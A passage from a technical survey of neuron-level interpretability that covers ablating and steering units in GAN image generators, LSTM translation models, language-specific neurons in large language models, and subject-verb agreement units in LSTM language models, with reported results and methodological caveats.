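| StyleGAN2, horses | 1.056 | 1.053 | 1.054 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 1.075 | 1.069 | 1.097 |

The correction helped on all four StyleGAN2 models, though hardly at all on horses. On Progressive GAN bedrooms and churches, it made bad images worse. Jeong and colleagues think that images with severe defects may need a more sophisticated method than ablation. Their method selects different units from those in *GAN Dissection*, so the failure shows that whether such a repair works depends on how one chooses the units, and it does not contradict the original result. The results lack a control with random units.

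Some artifacts have a cause that switching off units cannot remove, whichever units are chosen. The first version of StyleGAN often produced blotches resembling drops of water. As De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) recount in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, StyleGAN's developers traced the blotches to the way the network normalized its channels, and changed the design for StyleGAN2.

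### Painting with units

The insertion and ablation experiments also led to an editing tool. The user picks a concept, such as a tree, door or dome, and paints over part of a generated image. The tool associates each concept with 20 units. Drawing activates these units at the painted positions, and erasing sets them to zero. The generator then computes the pixels. When a user painted a dome on a church, for example, the dome replaced the steeple and joined the rest of the building.

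Editing a real photograph is harder, because the photograph has no activations to change. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, solved this in three steps. They first search for fourth-layer activations from which the generator produces something close to the photograph. They then change these activations in the region the user has painted:

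new activation = (1 − α)·z + α·s·p

Here z is the old activation, and α is 1 for the concept's units inside the painted region and 0 everywhere else. The value p is the unit's average activation for the concept, and s is a strength the user can set. Setting s to 0 ablates the units, and setting it above 0 inserts the concept. Taking p from another photograph makes the new object look like the one in that photograph.

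The third step is necessary because the first only approximates the photograph. The church generator cannot produce some objects, such as people and cars, so they are missing from the reconstruction. The researchers keep the early layers fixed and train small adjustments to the later ones until the generator reproduces the photograph everywhere outside the painted region. This takes just under 30 seconds per edit.

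206 people compared edited photographs in pairs. They preferred the generator's image without the third step over the full method in only 37.4 percent of comparisons. Laplacian pyramid blending, the best of the ordinary techniques for pasting part of one image into another, was preferred over the full method in 47.2 percent. The test used only 20 edited images, so that margin may not hold for others. Every method received the same new object from the same generator, so the comparisons measured how well each one blended it into the photograph. They provide little evidence of how reliably the units produce the object a user asks for.

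Ablation is limited in the editor too. When a user tried to remove all the chairs from a room, distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained. Bau and colleagues attribute this to units that represent several things at once, which prevents any edit from affecting only the chairs.

### Groups of channels and single channels

*GAN Dissection* starts from a list of named objects and looks for units that match them. A month later, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, proposed a method that doesn't need such a list. They argued that the activity of many neurons can be too closely linked to treat each neuron separately, so they looked for groups of channels that they could change independently of the rest.

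Their basic experiment makes a hybrid of two images. They generate both, copy the values of some channels from the second into the first, and run the later layers to produce the hybrid. The copied values are ones the network itself produced, as in the swap that Tigges and colleagues later used for sentiment. Averaging the resulting change over many pairs of images gives each channel an influence map, which shows the parts of the picture it affects. They then group channels with similar maps.

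In a network that generates faces, the channels fell into three groups: one for the background, one for the face and one for the hair. Sorting different samples of the channels put more than 90 percent of them into the same groups each time. With four groups, the agreement dropped considerably. Swapping one group transferred, for example, one person's facial features to another while leaving the hair in place. In BigGAN, a generator for 1,000 kinds of object, mixing a koala with a teddy bear produced a teddy bear in a tree. In some of the larger networks, swapping channels had a noticeable effect only when done in two successive layers.

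Besserve and colleagues call a group of channels modular if every set of values it can take can occur with every set of values the other channels in the layer can take. Suppose the group and the rest of the layer each have two possible states, 1 and 2. The group is a module if all four combinations occur. If only (1, 1) and (2, 2) occur, switching just the group from 2 to 1 creates (1, 2), which the later layers have never received. The resulting image may be one the generator could not have produced without the intervention.

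By this definition, the 20 door units are not a module, assuming that the generator never normally activates them in the sky. Activating them there creates a combination that the later layers did not receive in training. The missing door then shows how the generator handles an unfamiliar state. In ordinary images, the generator may keep doors out of the sky differently, by leaving the door units inactive there.

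Later work on StyleGAN2 returned to single channels. StyleGAN2 uses a separate network to convert the random numbers into style parameters, rather than feeding them directly into the first layer. Each channel has one style parameter, which scales it up or down across the whole image. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) examined the effect of changing a single style parameter. Unlike a clamp, this keeps the channel's pattern and only makes it stronger or weaker.

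The researchers first computed how a tiny change in each channel would affect every part of the image, and compared the affected area with regions such as hair, mouth or clothes. They called a channel locally active if it affected the same region in most of 1,000 images. In the face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels that shape the image (31 percent) were locally active, compared with 15 percent in a generator of cars and 8 percent in one of bedrooms.

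Many of these channels had very specific effects. For example, separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. For each region of the face, the researchers themselves judged which of the ten most localized channels had meaningful effects, and they counted between four and ten.

Wu and colleagues also searched in the other direction, from an attribute to its channel. They took images that had the attribute, such as gray hair, and calculated how far each style parameter differed from its overall average, in units of its standard deviation. They then ranked the parameters by

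|average difference| / spread of the differences

A parameter ranks highly if it is unusual in the same way in nearly all the examples. The ranking is only correlational, so the researchers changed the top 30 parameters for each attribute and inspected the images. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one parameter that controlled the attribute by itself. In 14 of those 16 cases, the top-ranked parameter did so. Gray hair, black hair and gender each had only one such parameter. Attributes that cover many looks had several. For bangs, each parameter produced a different hairstyle.

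The researchers compared these single channels with two earlier methods for finding directions in StyleGAN, which combine many dimensions. They tested gender, gray hair and lipstick, changing each attribute by the same amount with every method and using classifiers to measure how much other attributes changed. The single channels caused the fewest side effects for all three attributes, at every strength tested. The earlier methods tended to add wrinkles along with gray hair, or to lighten the face along with lipstick.

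But these three are among the 16 attributes, out of 26, that a single channel could change without changing others. No single channel did this for the other ten, which include looking young, being chubby and having high cheekbones. It is also unclear how much the success of single channels depends on StyleGAN2's design. Wu and colleagues compared different sets of parameters within StyleGAN2, and did not test whether one channel in a Progressive GAN could make the changes that took 20 units in *GAN Dissection*.

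## Finding and changing neurons in machine translation

A translation model's decoder builds each sentence from the encoder's hidden states, so if an encoder neuron carries the tense of a verb, changing that neuron's activation should change the tense in the translation. Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) tested this for tense, number and grammatical gender in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. (David Bau, of the GAN experiments, is a different researcher.) They also proposed a way to find important neurons without choosing in advance which properties to look for.

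### Neurons that track length

In 2016, Shi, Knight and Yuret asked why neural translations are the right length. A neural system stops when it produces an end marker, and nobody programs it to wait for a suitable number of words. Earlier statistical systems explicitly scored the length of a translation against that of the source. According to *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020), the designers of those systems still had to add a bonus for each word to prevent short translations.

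Shi, Knight and Yuret found neurons that track length and position. Such a neuron can work as a counter. For example, the encoder might raise its value by 0.05 for each source word, and the decoder might lower it by 0.05 for each word it produces. If the end marker stays improbable while the value is well above zero, the translation will be about as long as the source.

Researchers found these neurons from their activations, which does not show how much the length of a translation depends on them. Later results suggest that translation systems control length imperfectly. When Stahlberg and Byrne searched exhaustively for the most probable translations in 2019, up to half of those in one test were empty. The probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its words, so 20 words with a probability of 0.7 each give only about 0.0008. An empty translation is more probable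 than that if the end marker has a probability of 0.001 at the first step. Ordinary systems produce fewer empty translations because they consider far fewer candidates, and many also divide each score by the length. But training should have made an immediate end marker much less likely, and *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* describes this failure as a mystery that earlier work had not solved.

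Lakew, Di Gangi and Federico later controlled the length of translations by training Transformers to accept instructions about length rather than by changing neurons. In *Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation* (2019), they either gave the model a category for the ratio of target to source length or added length information to the numbers that encode each word's position.

### Neurons that reappear in separately trained models

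Bau and colleagues trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models for each language. The other three only copied English sentences. The three models for each language used different training sets of 500,000 sentences. Each encoder had two layers of 500 neurons, and the researchers studied the upper layer. The decoder used attention, so at every step it could draw on the hidden states of all the source words.

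Their idea was that separately trained models learn similar things, so a neuron that has a counterpart in other models is probably important. The counterpart can have any number, because the training process assigns neurons to jobs arbitrarily. But all 18 encoders read English, so the researchers could run the same sentences through them and compare the activations word by word. They ranked the neurons in four ways:

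- Maximum correlation finds the neuron in any other model whose activations correlate most strongly with those of the neuron in question, and uses that correlation as the score.
- Minimum correlation finds the best match in each of the other models separately and uses the weakest of these matches.
- Regression predicts the neuron from all 500 neurons of another model and ranks it by the error, with the smallest errors first. This can find information that the other model spreads over many neurons.
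- SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) ranks directions instead of neurons. It keeps enough directions to account for 99 percent of the variation in each model, then looks for combinations of them that correlate strongly between two models.

Both correlation rankings ignore the sign, since one model may use high values for the present tense where another uses low ones. Here is an invented example with three models, in which neurons A and B belong to model 1:

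| Neuron | Best match in model 2 | Best match in model 3 | Maximum correlation | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | −0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Neuron A ranks first by maximum correlation because it has one very close counterpart, while B ranks first by minimum correlation because both of the other models have a similar neuron.

The rankings also picked out different kinds of neurons. In one English-Spanish model, eight of the top ten neurons by minimum correlation mainly tracked a word's position in the sentence, like the neurons found in 2016. Position alone explained 92 percent of the variation in neuron 464. Regression gave higher ranks to neurons that respond to particular words, such as neuron 260, which responds to "and" and "or". This tendency was stronger in SVCCA, where only one of the top ten directions mainly tracked position.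 Bau and colleagues infer that a few neurons are enough to represent position, while information about the current word is often spread over several.

Other neurons responded to parentheses, dates, plural nouns or the start of a noun phrase. One neuron in an English-Arabic model was positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". It made mistakes on nouns ending in "s", such as "videos". Its best counterparts in the three French models had correlations of −0.69, −0.58 and −0.48. The correlations were weaker in the Chinese models (−0.51, −0.30 and −0.18), whose target language does not usually mark tense, and weaker still in the models that only copied English (−0.33, −0.19 and −0.03). A copying model can reproduce "held" without representing its tense, so this pattern suggests that the neuron developed because translation required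 it.

### Erasing shared neurons

To find out whether the translators use the shared neurons, the researchers erased more and more of them, starting from the top or the bottom of each ranking. They measured the damage with BLEU, the standard automatic score for translations, which counts how many of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in a human translation:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁·p₂·p₃·p₄)^(1/4)

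Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine translation that also occur in the human one, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. B is 1 unless the machine translation is shorter than the human one, in which case it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the human translation and c is the length of the machine translation. With shares of 0.7, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25 and no length penalty, BLEU is 41.8. If the machine translation is 10 percent shorter than the human one, BLEU falls to 37.4.

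Bau and colleagues ran the whole encoder as usual, then set the chosen neurons to zero in the hidden states of every source word before starting the decoder. The zeros could not affect the encoder's calculations, so the test measures only how losing those neurons affects the decoder.

Erasing the top 50 neurons (10 percent) of an English-Spanish model lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points with any of the three neuron rankings, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. The researchers also erased SVCCA directions by keeping only the part of each hidden state that lay along the remaining directions. Erasing just five of the top directions lowered BLEU by 15 points. Other language pairs showed the same difference between top and bottom.

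So neurons that several models share matter more to the translation than neurons that no other model has. But the researchers compared the top of each ranking with the bottom, not with random neurons, so part of the difference may come from neurons at the bottom that do very little. A direction can also contain much more of the variation in the hidden state than one neuron does, in which case erasing five directions disturbs the hidden state more than erasing five neurons. BLEU also combines different kinds of damage in one score. Many of the top neurons track position, so erasing them might produce translations of the wrong length, which would lower the score even if the word choice were good.

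### Turning the past into the present

Shared neurons need not correspond to any property that someone wants to control, so the steering experiments used a different ranking, based on labels. The procedure has five steps:

1. Software labels the words in a set of English sentences and their translations with the property of interest, such as tense.
2. An alignment program matches each English word with the word that translates it.
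3. For every encoder neuron, a simple statistical model tries to predict the property of the translated word from the neuron's activation on the English word. The neurons with the best predictions become the candidates.
4. The researchers choose English words with one value of the property, such as the past tense, and set one or more candidate neurons to a fixed value α on those words. The decoder then produces a new translation.
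5. The software labels and aligns the new translation. The change counts as a success if the English word now matches a word with the desired property.

The fixed value depends on the neuron's average activations for the two values of the property:

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Bau and colleagues set a neuron to α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ is its average for the property they are changing from, μ₂ is its average for the property they are changing to, and β sets the strength of the change. Suppose a neuron averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.3 on present-tense ones. To turn past into present, μ₁ is −0.4 and μ₂ is 0.3. With β = 1, α is −0.4 + (−0.7) = −1.1, which is further from the present-tense average. With β = −1, α is 0.3, the present-tense average. By these definitions, β has to be negative. If μ₁ and μ₂ were swapped, β = 0 would give the present-tense average and a positive β would go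 beyond it, which may be what the researchers intended.

Tense was the easiest property to change. In an English-Spanish model, setting the single most predictive neuron gave these results:

| Change | Words | Desired tense | Original tense | Both tenses | Neither tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1,225 | 67% | 7% | 1% | 25% |
| Present to past | 3,235 | 49% | 8% | 1% | 42% |

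Few verbs kept their original tense. Most failures produced no tense at all, which the researchers call a partial success. A missing tense could also mean that the change damaged the translation or that the alignment program failed to find the right word.

BLEU fell by about 2 points at the setting with the highest success rate. Some loss was unavoidable because the human translation keeps the original tense and BLEU counts a correctly changed verb as an error.

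The best success rates were 37 percent for number and 21 percent for gender, each from changing five neurons. Changing more neurons did not help.

In one example, the model normally translated "The interested parties" as "Las partes interesadas". When the researchers set a number neuron to 0.125 on the word "parties", the model wrote "La parte interesada". The article and adjective also became singular, although the researchers had changed the neuron only on the noun. They attribute this to the decoder, which has learned which Spanish words go together. At 0.5 and above, the output was "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless.

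Some of the tense examples needed values of 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. These are far outside an LSTM's range of −1 to 1, so the decoder had never received anything like them during training. At −50, the Chinese model added an expression for an action in progress, which changed "supported" to "is supporting".

### What the success rates leave open

The experiments have no control that sets a random neuron to a similar value. This matters for the change from past to present because present-tense verbs were more than twice as common as past-tense ones in the test, so a decoder that loses information about tense might fall back on the present. The change from present to past succeeded less often, but it is better evidence that the neuron carries tense because it moves the output away from the more common tense. The reported counts also omit how often the unaltered model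 already used the "wrong" tense.

Bau and colleagues conjecture that gender and number are harder to change because more neurons share the information. If so, changing five neurons may not be enough, but it is puzzling that changing more did not help. Other results also fit the conjecture poorly. One neuron in an English-Spanish model detected plural nouns with an F1 score of 0.87 (F1 combines the share of plurals it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect). The tense neuron in the English-Arabic model scored only 0.56. These scores come from different models and tasks, but they do not suggest that number is spread across more neurons than tense.

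The target language may explain part of the difference. Almost any Spanish verb can be past or present, but most nouns have a fixed gender. "Cuestiones" ("questions") has no masculine form, so the translation could become masculine only if the model used a different noun, "temas". A low success rate may therefore reflect a lack of suitable words rather than where the model stores gender information. Counting successes separately for nouns with both forms, such as the Spanish words for a male and a female teacher, would help distinguish the two explanations.

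That would also be closer to the problem the researchers hoped to solve. They had noticed that Google Translate translated a genderless Turkish sentence as "he is a doctor" and a similar one as "she is a nurse". The published gender examples concern words such as "parties" and "questions", so they give no evidence about bias in descriptions of people.

### Neurons for whole languages

The translation models of 2018 each produced one language, but a large language model can write in dozens. In 2024, two groups looked for the neurons that determine which language a model uses. They studied Transformers, in which every layer contains a feed-forward block that expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers and then compresses it. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons that most of these studies examine.

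Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron has an activation above zero in each language. They divide these rates by their sum to get shares q_k, then compute the entropy:

LAPE = −Σ q_k·log q_k

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. A neuron that is active on 60 percent of French words and 5 percent of words in each of three other languages has shares of 0.8 for French and 0.067 for each of the others, which give a score of 0.72. A neuron that is equally active in all four languages scores 1.39, the maximum. The researchers took the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest scores and kept only those active often enough in at least one language.

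In the largest version of LLaMA-2, with 70 billion weights, this gave about 23,000 neurons out of 2.29 million. Most languages had 5,000 to 6,000 of them, but English had only 836. The researchers set one language's neurons to zero and asked GPT-4 to rate the model's answers to general questions from 1 to 10:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
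|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Removing random neurons made little difference. Performance in each language fell most when its own neurons were removed, but performance in French fell almost as much when the Spanish neurons were removed, and vice versa. Many of these neurons are therefore not strictly language-specific.

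Tang and colleagues also raised neurons to their average activation in the desired language. LLaMA-2 often answers questions in the wrong language, but with this intervention the share of answers in the right language rose from 40 to 99 percent for Indonesian, from 60 to 97 for Vietnamese and from 73 to 90 for French.

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, scored each neuron by how well its average activation distinguished texts in one language from texts in five others. They selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, which were unusually inactive for that language. Then they fixed all 2,000 at their median values for the language and had the model generate text without a prompt. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the chosen language rose from 9 to 88 percent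 in a small XGLM model and from 12 to 93 percent in a BLOOM model, but only from 15 to 36 percent in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

Clamping a model's German neurons can make it write in German without making it translate. The researchers asked models for a translation "into a target language" without naming one. When they clamped LLaMA-2's German neurons, it answered in German 66 percent of the time, up from zero, and its BLEU score rose from 2.6 to 17.7. XGLM and BLOOM also produced more German, but usually not a translation, and one of them tended to write only the word "Deutsch".

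When the prompt named a language, clamping the neurons for a different language rarely changed the output language. If the prompt asked for German, clamping the French neurons produced French only 3 percent of the time. Clamping the German neurons when the model was already translating into German lowered the BLEU score from 32.8 to 24.4. Clamping many more than 1,000 to 10,000 neurons made the text collapse, much as extreme values had done in the translation models.

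### Do the changes improve the model?

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether activating a model's neurons for a language, such as Urdu, can help when the model does worse in that language than in English. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English, tested them in other languages and overwrote the neurons for the test language with fixed values, such as their averages.

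Overwriting language neurons with their average values did not consistently improve results. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, doing this with neurons chosen by LAPE changed Llama's accuracy from 70.0 to 70.4 percent in Urdu and from 80.5 to 79.5 percent in Vietnamese. On questions about Chinese texts, the share of exact answers fell from 56 to 10 percent. Choosing the neurons another way raised this share to 61 percent but lowered the scores for Vietnamese and Hindi. Training only the language neurons was no better than training random ones. The researchers suspect that the language neurons also carry information about the task, which overwriting destroys.

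They also argue that setting these neurons to zero may not switch them off, since many have slightly negative activations when inactive. Setting them to lower values did sometimes do more harm. But only some of their results support their claim that zero leaves task performance largely intact. Setting the LAPE neurons to zero lowered the share of exact answers in all six combinations of model and language, for example from 39 to 13 percent for Mistral Nemo in Vietnamese.

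Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, got better results by adding to activations than by overwriting them. They asked models six simple questions in 21 languages and tried to make the models answer in a different language. To do this, they switched off the neurons of the question's language and added the desired language's average activations to that language's neurons. With 5 percent of neurons selected, this worked 55.4 percent of the time in Llama 3.1, compared with 42.8 percent for overwriting. Adding may do less damage because, unlike overwriting, it preserves the differences between words.

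Gurgurov and colleagues also report better results on translation and other tasks, unlike Mondal's team, though most effects were modest or neutral. The two studies used different types of intervention, and only Mondal's team first trained the models on the task. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and reports gains from blending new values with the existing activations.

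Neurons work nearly as well as directions for choosing the output language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared methods in 32 languages on a version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions. A direction computed as a difference of average activations scored 84.5 percent, LAPE neurons scored 80.1 percent, and two kinds of prompt scored about 67 percent. In the six-question test, adding to neurons had done slightly better than a difference of averages, so the ranking depends on the test.

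### A control for the size of the change

Whether the selected neurons are necessary for a language remains disputed. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, set neurons to zero in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 and tested it with multiple-choice questions. They compared LAPE neurons with random ones and with neurons chosen by CRANE, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output. In this table, each column gives the percentage of correct answers in a language after the removal of neurons for that language:

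| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE | 45.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Random | 42.5 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| CRANE | 34.8 | 33.1 | 22.3 |

Removing LAPE neurons did less harm than removing the same number at random. This can be consistent with the fall in GPT-4's ratings, because picking an answer doesn't require writing in the language. Most of the CRANE neurons matter, but not only for their own language. Removing the Vietnamese set also lowered the English score by 10.6 points, and removing the Chinese set lowered the Vietnamese score more than the Chinese score.

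*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) found much more selective neurons. LAPE records only whether an activation is above zero, so it misses a neuron whose activation is negative in every language but much more negative in English. The new method compares each neuron's full range of activations in each language and selects neurons whose ranges hardly overlap. To remove a neuron's information about a language, it replaces the neuron's activation with its average for the other languages.

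In Llama 3.1, this raised the loss in the targeted language by 1.198 on average, which cut the typical probability of the right next token to less than a third of its original value. The loss in other languages rose by only 0.006. The researchers also ran a kind of control that the 2018 steering experiments lacked: they chose random neurons from the same layers and moved each by as many standard deviations as its counterpart. This raised the loss by 0.013, both in the targeted language and in the others. The damage therefore depended on which neurons they changed.

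The method also found two groups of English neurons, one positive on English text and one negative, with different effects on the output language. When the researchers tried to switch the output from English to six other languages, changing the positive group succeeded 15 percent of the time and changing the negative group 75 percent. When they tried to switch from those languages to English, the rates were 96 percent for the positive group and 71 percent for the negative. These interventions also changed neurons for the other language, so the figures do not measure the effect of the English neurons alone.

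## Switching off grammar neurons in recurrent language models

In the translation experiments, Anthony Bau and colleagues could change the number of a noun in at most 37 percent of cases, and they suspected that many neurons share information about number. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues studied a language model that depends heavily on two of 1,300 neurons to track number. When they set one to zero, the model often lost track of singular subjects in longer sentences, and setting the other to zero had the same effect on plural subjects.

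### The agreement test

An English verb in the present tense must match its subject in number. In "The boy near the cars greets", the verb has to match "boy", although the plural noun "cars" is closer. To test a language model, researchers give it the beginning of the sentence and compare the probabilities it assigns to "greets" and "greet". The model passes if the correct form is more probable, so guessing would score 50 percent.

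Lakretz and colleagues used an LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. It has two layers of 650 units. Lakretz's team generated 600 test sentences for each combination of template and grammatical number, and added a set of natural sentences. Then they set each unit to zero in turn and repeated the tests.

Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. These are the cases in which removing one of them lowered accuracy by at least 10 points:

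| Example | Intact model | Unit removed | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | 988 | 82% |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 988 | 54.2% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | 988 | 54.0% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 776 | 79.2% |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 776 | 39.9% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 776 | 78.3% |
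| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 776 | 48.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 776 | 63.7% |
| Natural sentences, mixed | 93.9% | 776 | 75.3% |

Removing unit 988 severely reduced accuracy only when the subject was singular, and removing unit 776 did so only when it was plural. Removing any other unit did not consistently lower accuracy to around chance on the harder sentences. Removing any single unit made little difference when the verb directly followed the subject or when only "probably" or "most probably" came between them.

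Accuracy on "The boy near the cars" stayed near 50 percent, perhaps because unit 776 was still working and did not register a plural subject. Accuracy would have fallen towards zero if the remaining units had simply matched the verb to the nearest noun.

Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy on the natural sentences by less than 10 points. The templates were useful because a researcher who had used only this mixed set could easily have overlooked the unit. The model may also need less information about the subject to predict plural verbs. "Greet" is both the plural form and the infinitive, which makes it more common than "greets", and a model that has lost information about the subject's number will tend to choose the more common form.

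### How the gates hold the number

To carry grammatical number from subject to verb, a unit has to store it at the subject and keep it unchanged through the nouns that follow. It can do this with the forget gate f, which scales its old value, and the input gate i, which scales the new candidate g.

When the model reads "boy" in "The boy near the cars greets", unit 988's forget gate closes and clears the old value, while its input gate opens and admits a negative value that represents a singular subject. Over the next words, the forget gate (f) stays near 1 and the input gate (i) near 0. If the cell holds −0.8 when the model reaches "cars", and f is 0.98, i is 0.02 and the candidate value g is 0.9, the new value is −0.784 + 0.018 = −0.766, so "cars" hardly changes it. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The weights from unit 988 to singular verb forms are mostly negative, so multiplying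 them by the unit's negative activation makes "greets" more probable.

Unit 776 works the same way for plural subjects. Each unit's input gate opens mainly for subjects of the number it tracks, so unit 988 should hold a value close to zero when the subject is plural. Setting it to zero then changes little, which explains why each ablation harmed only one kind of sentence.

The recorded gates followed this pattern, except that the input gate was still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the school buses", the number comes from the second noun, so a gate that closed immediately after "school" would miss it.

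### Short-range units

Since removing one unit did not affect the easy sentences, other units must also encode grammatical number. To test how they do this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from all units except 776 and 988. They trained it on activations at the subject and tested it at later words, using sentences whose two nouns differed in number. The classifier worked well for several words, but at the second noun it began to give the opposite answer almost every time. The other units still represented number, but they now represented the second noun's number instead of the subject's.

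The researchers found ten such short-range units in the second layer. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. This is evidence that the two kinds of unit back each other up, like the pairs of units in the digit network. Either kind can track the subject's number when the verb is close by, but only units 776 and 988 can do so reliably when another noun comes between them.

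The backup short-range units may also cause mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units almost always held the right grammatical number, even when the model chose the wrong verb. They suggested that the short-range units sometimes outweigh the long-range ones, but did not test this.

### A unit that tracks sentence structure

The gates have to open and close at the right words, so something in the network must track where the subject's phrase ends. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They labeled every word in a set of sentences with the number of phrases still open at that point. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the number rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". They chose examples in which the number did not simply grow with the word's position. A linear model predicted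 the number from the hidden state with an R² of 0.85.

A few units had unusually large weights in the linear model. Removing them together impaired agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size did, although for one type of sentence the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

One of them, unit 1150, has an especially clear pattern. Its cell value rises from the subject to the main verb and then drops sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to both number units are also exceptionally strong, with weights to their forget gates 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and weights to their input gates 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which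 preserves the stored number. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates the other way, so the number units can store the number of a new subject.

This is an unusually complete account of how a network does something, but the evidence for unit 1150's role is weaker than for the number units. The researchers had removed every unit individually, and only removing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy to chance. If the gates depended entirely on unit 1150, removing it should have done similar damage, so other units probably help to control them. Lakretz and colleagues don't report a more direct test, which would be to clamp unit 1150 at a negative value after "boy" and check whether the number units then take their number from "cars".

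### Searching for groups of units

Removing units one at a time can miss those that work only in combination, but 1,300 units contain about 118 billion groups of four. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, replaced the exhaustive search with an optimizer. They worked with the same LSTM and changed its hidden state h to

(1 − m)·h + m·b

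where m is 1 for the units to change and 0 for the rest, and b holds the new values. The optimizer learns both m and b. It tries to make the model choose the other form of the verb while changing as few units as possible and disturbing the rest of its predictions as little as possible.

The researchers reversed the model's choice in 99.3 percent of sentences by overwriting an average of 3.3 units at every word. Across 25 runs, the optimizer selected units 776, 79 and 498 every time and unit 988 in 44 percent of runs. The earlier search had missed units 79 and 498. The learned values were often far from zero. For unit 776, they averaged −1.00 for one grammatical number and 0.52 for the other.

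Overwriting five units of the hidden state only at the subject reversed 88.8 percent of choices. The units in these solutions were all in the first layer, by Lakretz and colleagues' numbering, and did not include 776 or 988. De Cao and colleagues propose that these units start the storage of number, while other units or the cell states hold it afterwards. This fits how an LSTM works, because overwriting unit 776's hidden state at a single word would not replace the number stored in its cell.

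These results show that a few units are enough to control agreement, but not that the model normally relies on all of them. The claim that these units do nothing else is also hard to judge, because the researchers trained and tested the interventions on short sentences from Lakretz and colleagues' templates. The approach also worked on five newly trained copies of the model, reversing 88.7 percent of choices with an average of 4.7 units.

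### Nudging the whole hidden state

A year before Lakretz and colleagues, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) improved the same LSTM's subject-verb agreement without singling out any neuron, in *Under the Hood*. They trained classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the model later chose the wrong verb, the classifiers were less accurate from the subject onward. The model often seemed to encode the wrong number at the subject, before any other noun had appeared.

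So they intervened at the subject. They paused the model after that word, ran the classifiers on the hidden state and cell values of each layer, and compared the predictions with the correct answer. Let E be the classifier's error. They changed the activations h to

h − 0.5·∂E/∂h

which moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and then let the model continue. For a logistic classifier with weights w, this adds 0.5·(1 − P)·w or subtracts it, depending on the correct number, where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. If P is 0.9, the step is only 0.05·w. If P is 0.2, it is 0.4·w. The method therefore steers along a direction and makes the largest corrections where the classifier is most wrong.

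Agreement accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the originals. The test set contained only 41 natural sentences, so the first gain was a rise from 32 to 35 correct answers. The 369 nonsense sentences provide better evidence, with a rise from 261 to 279.

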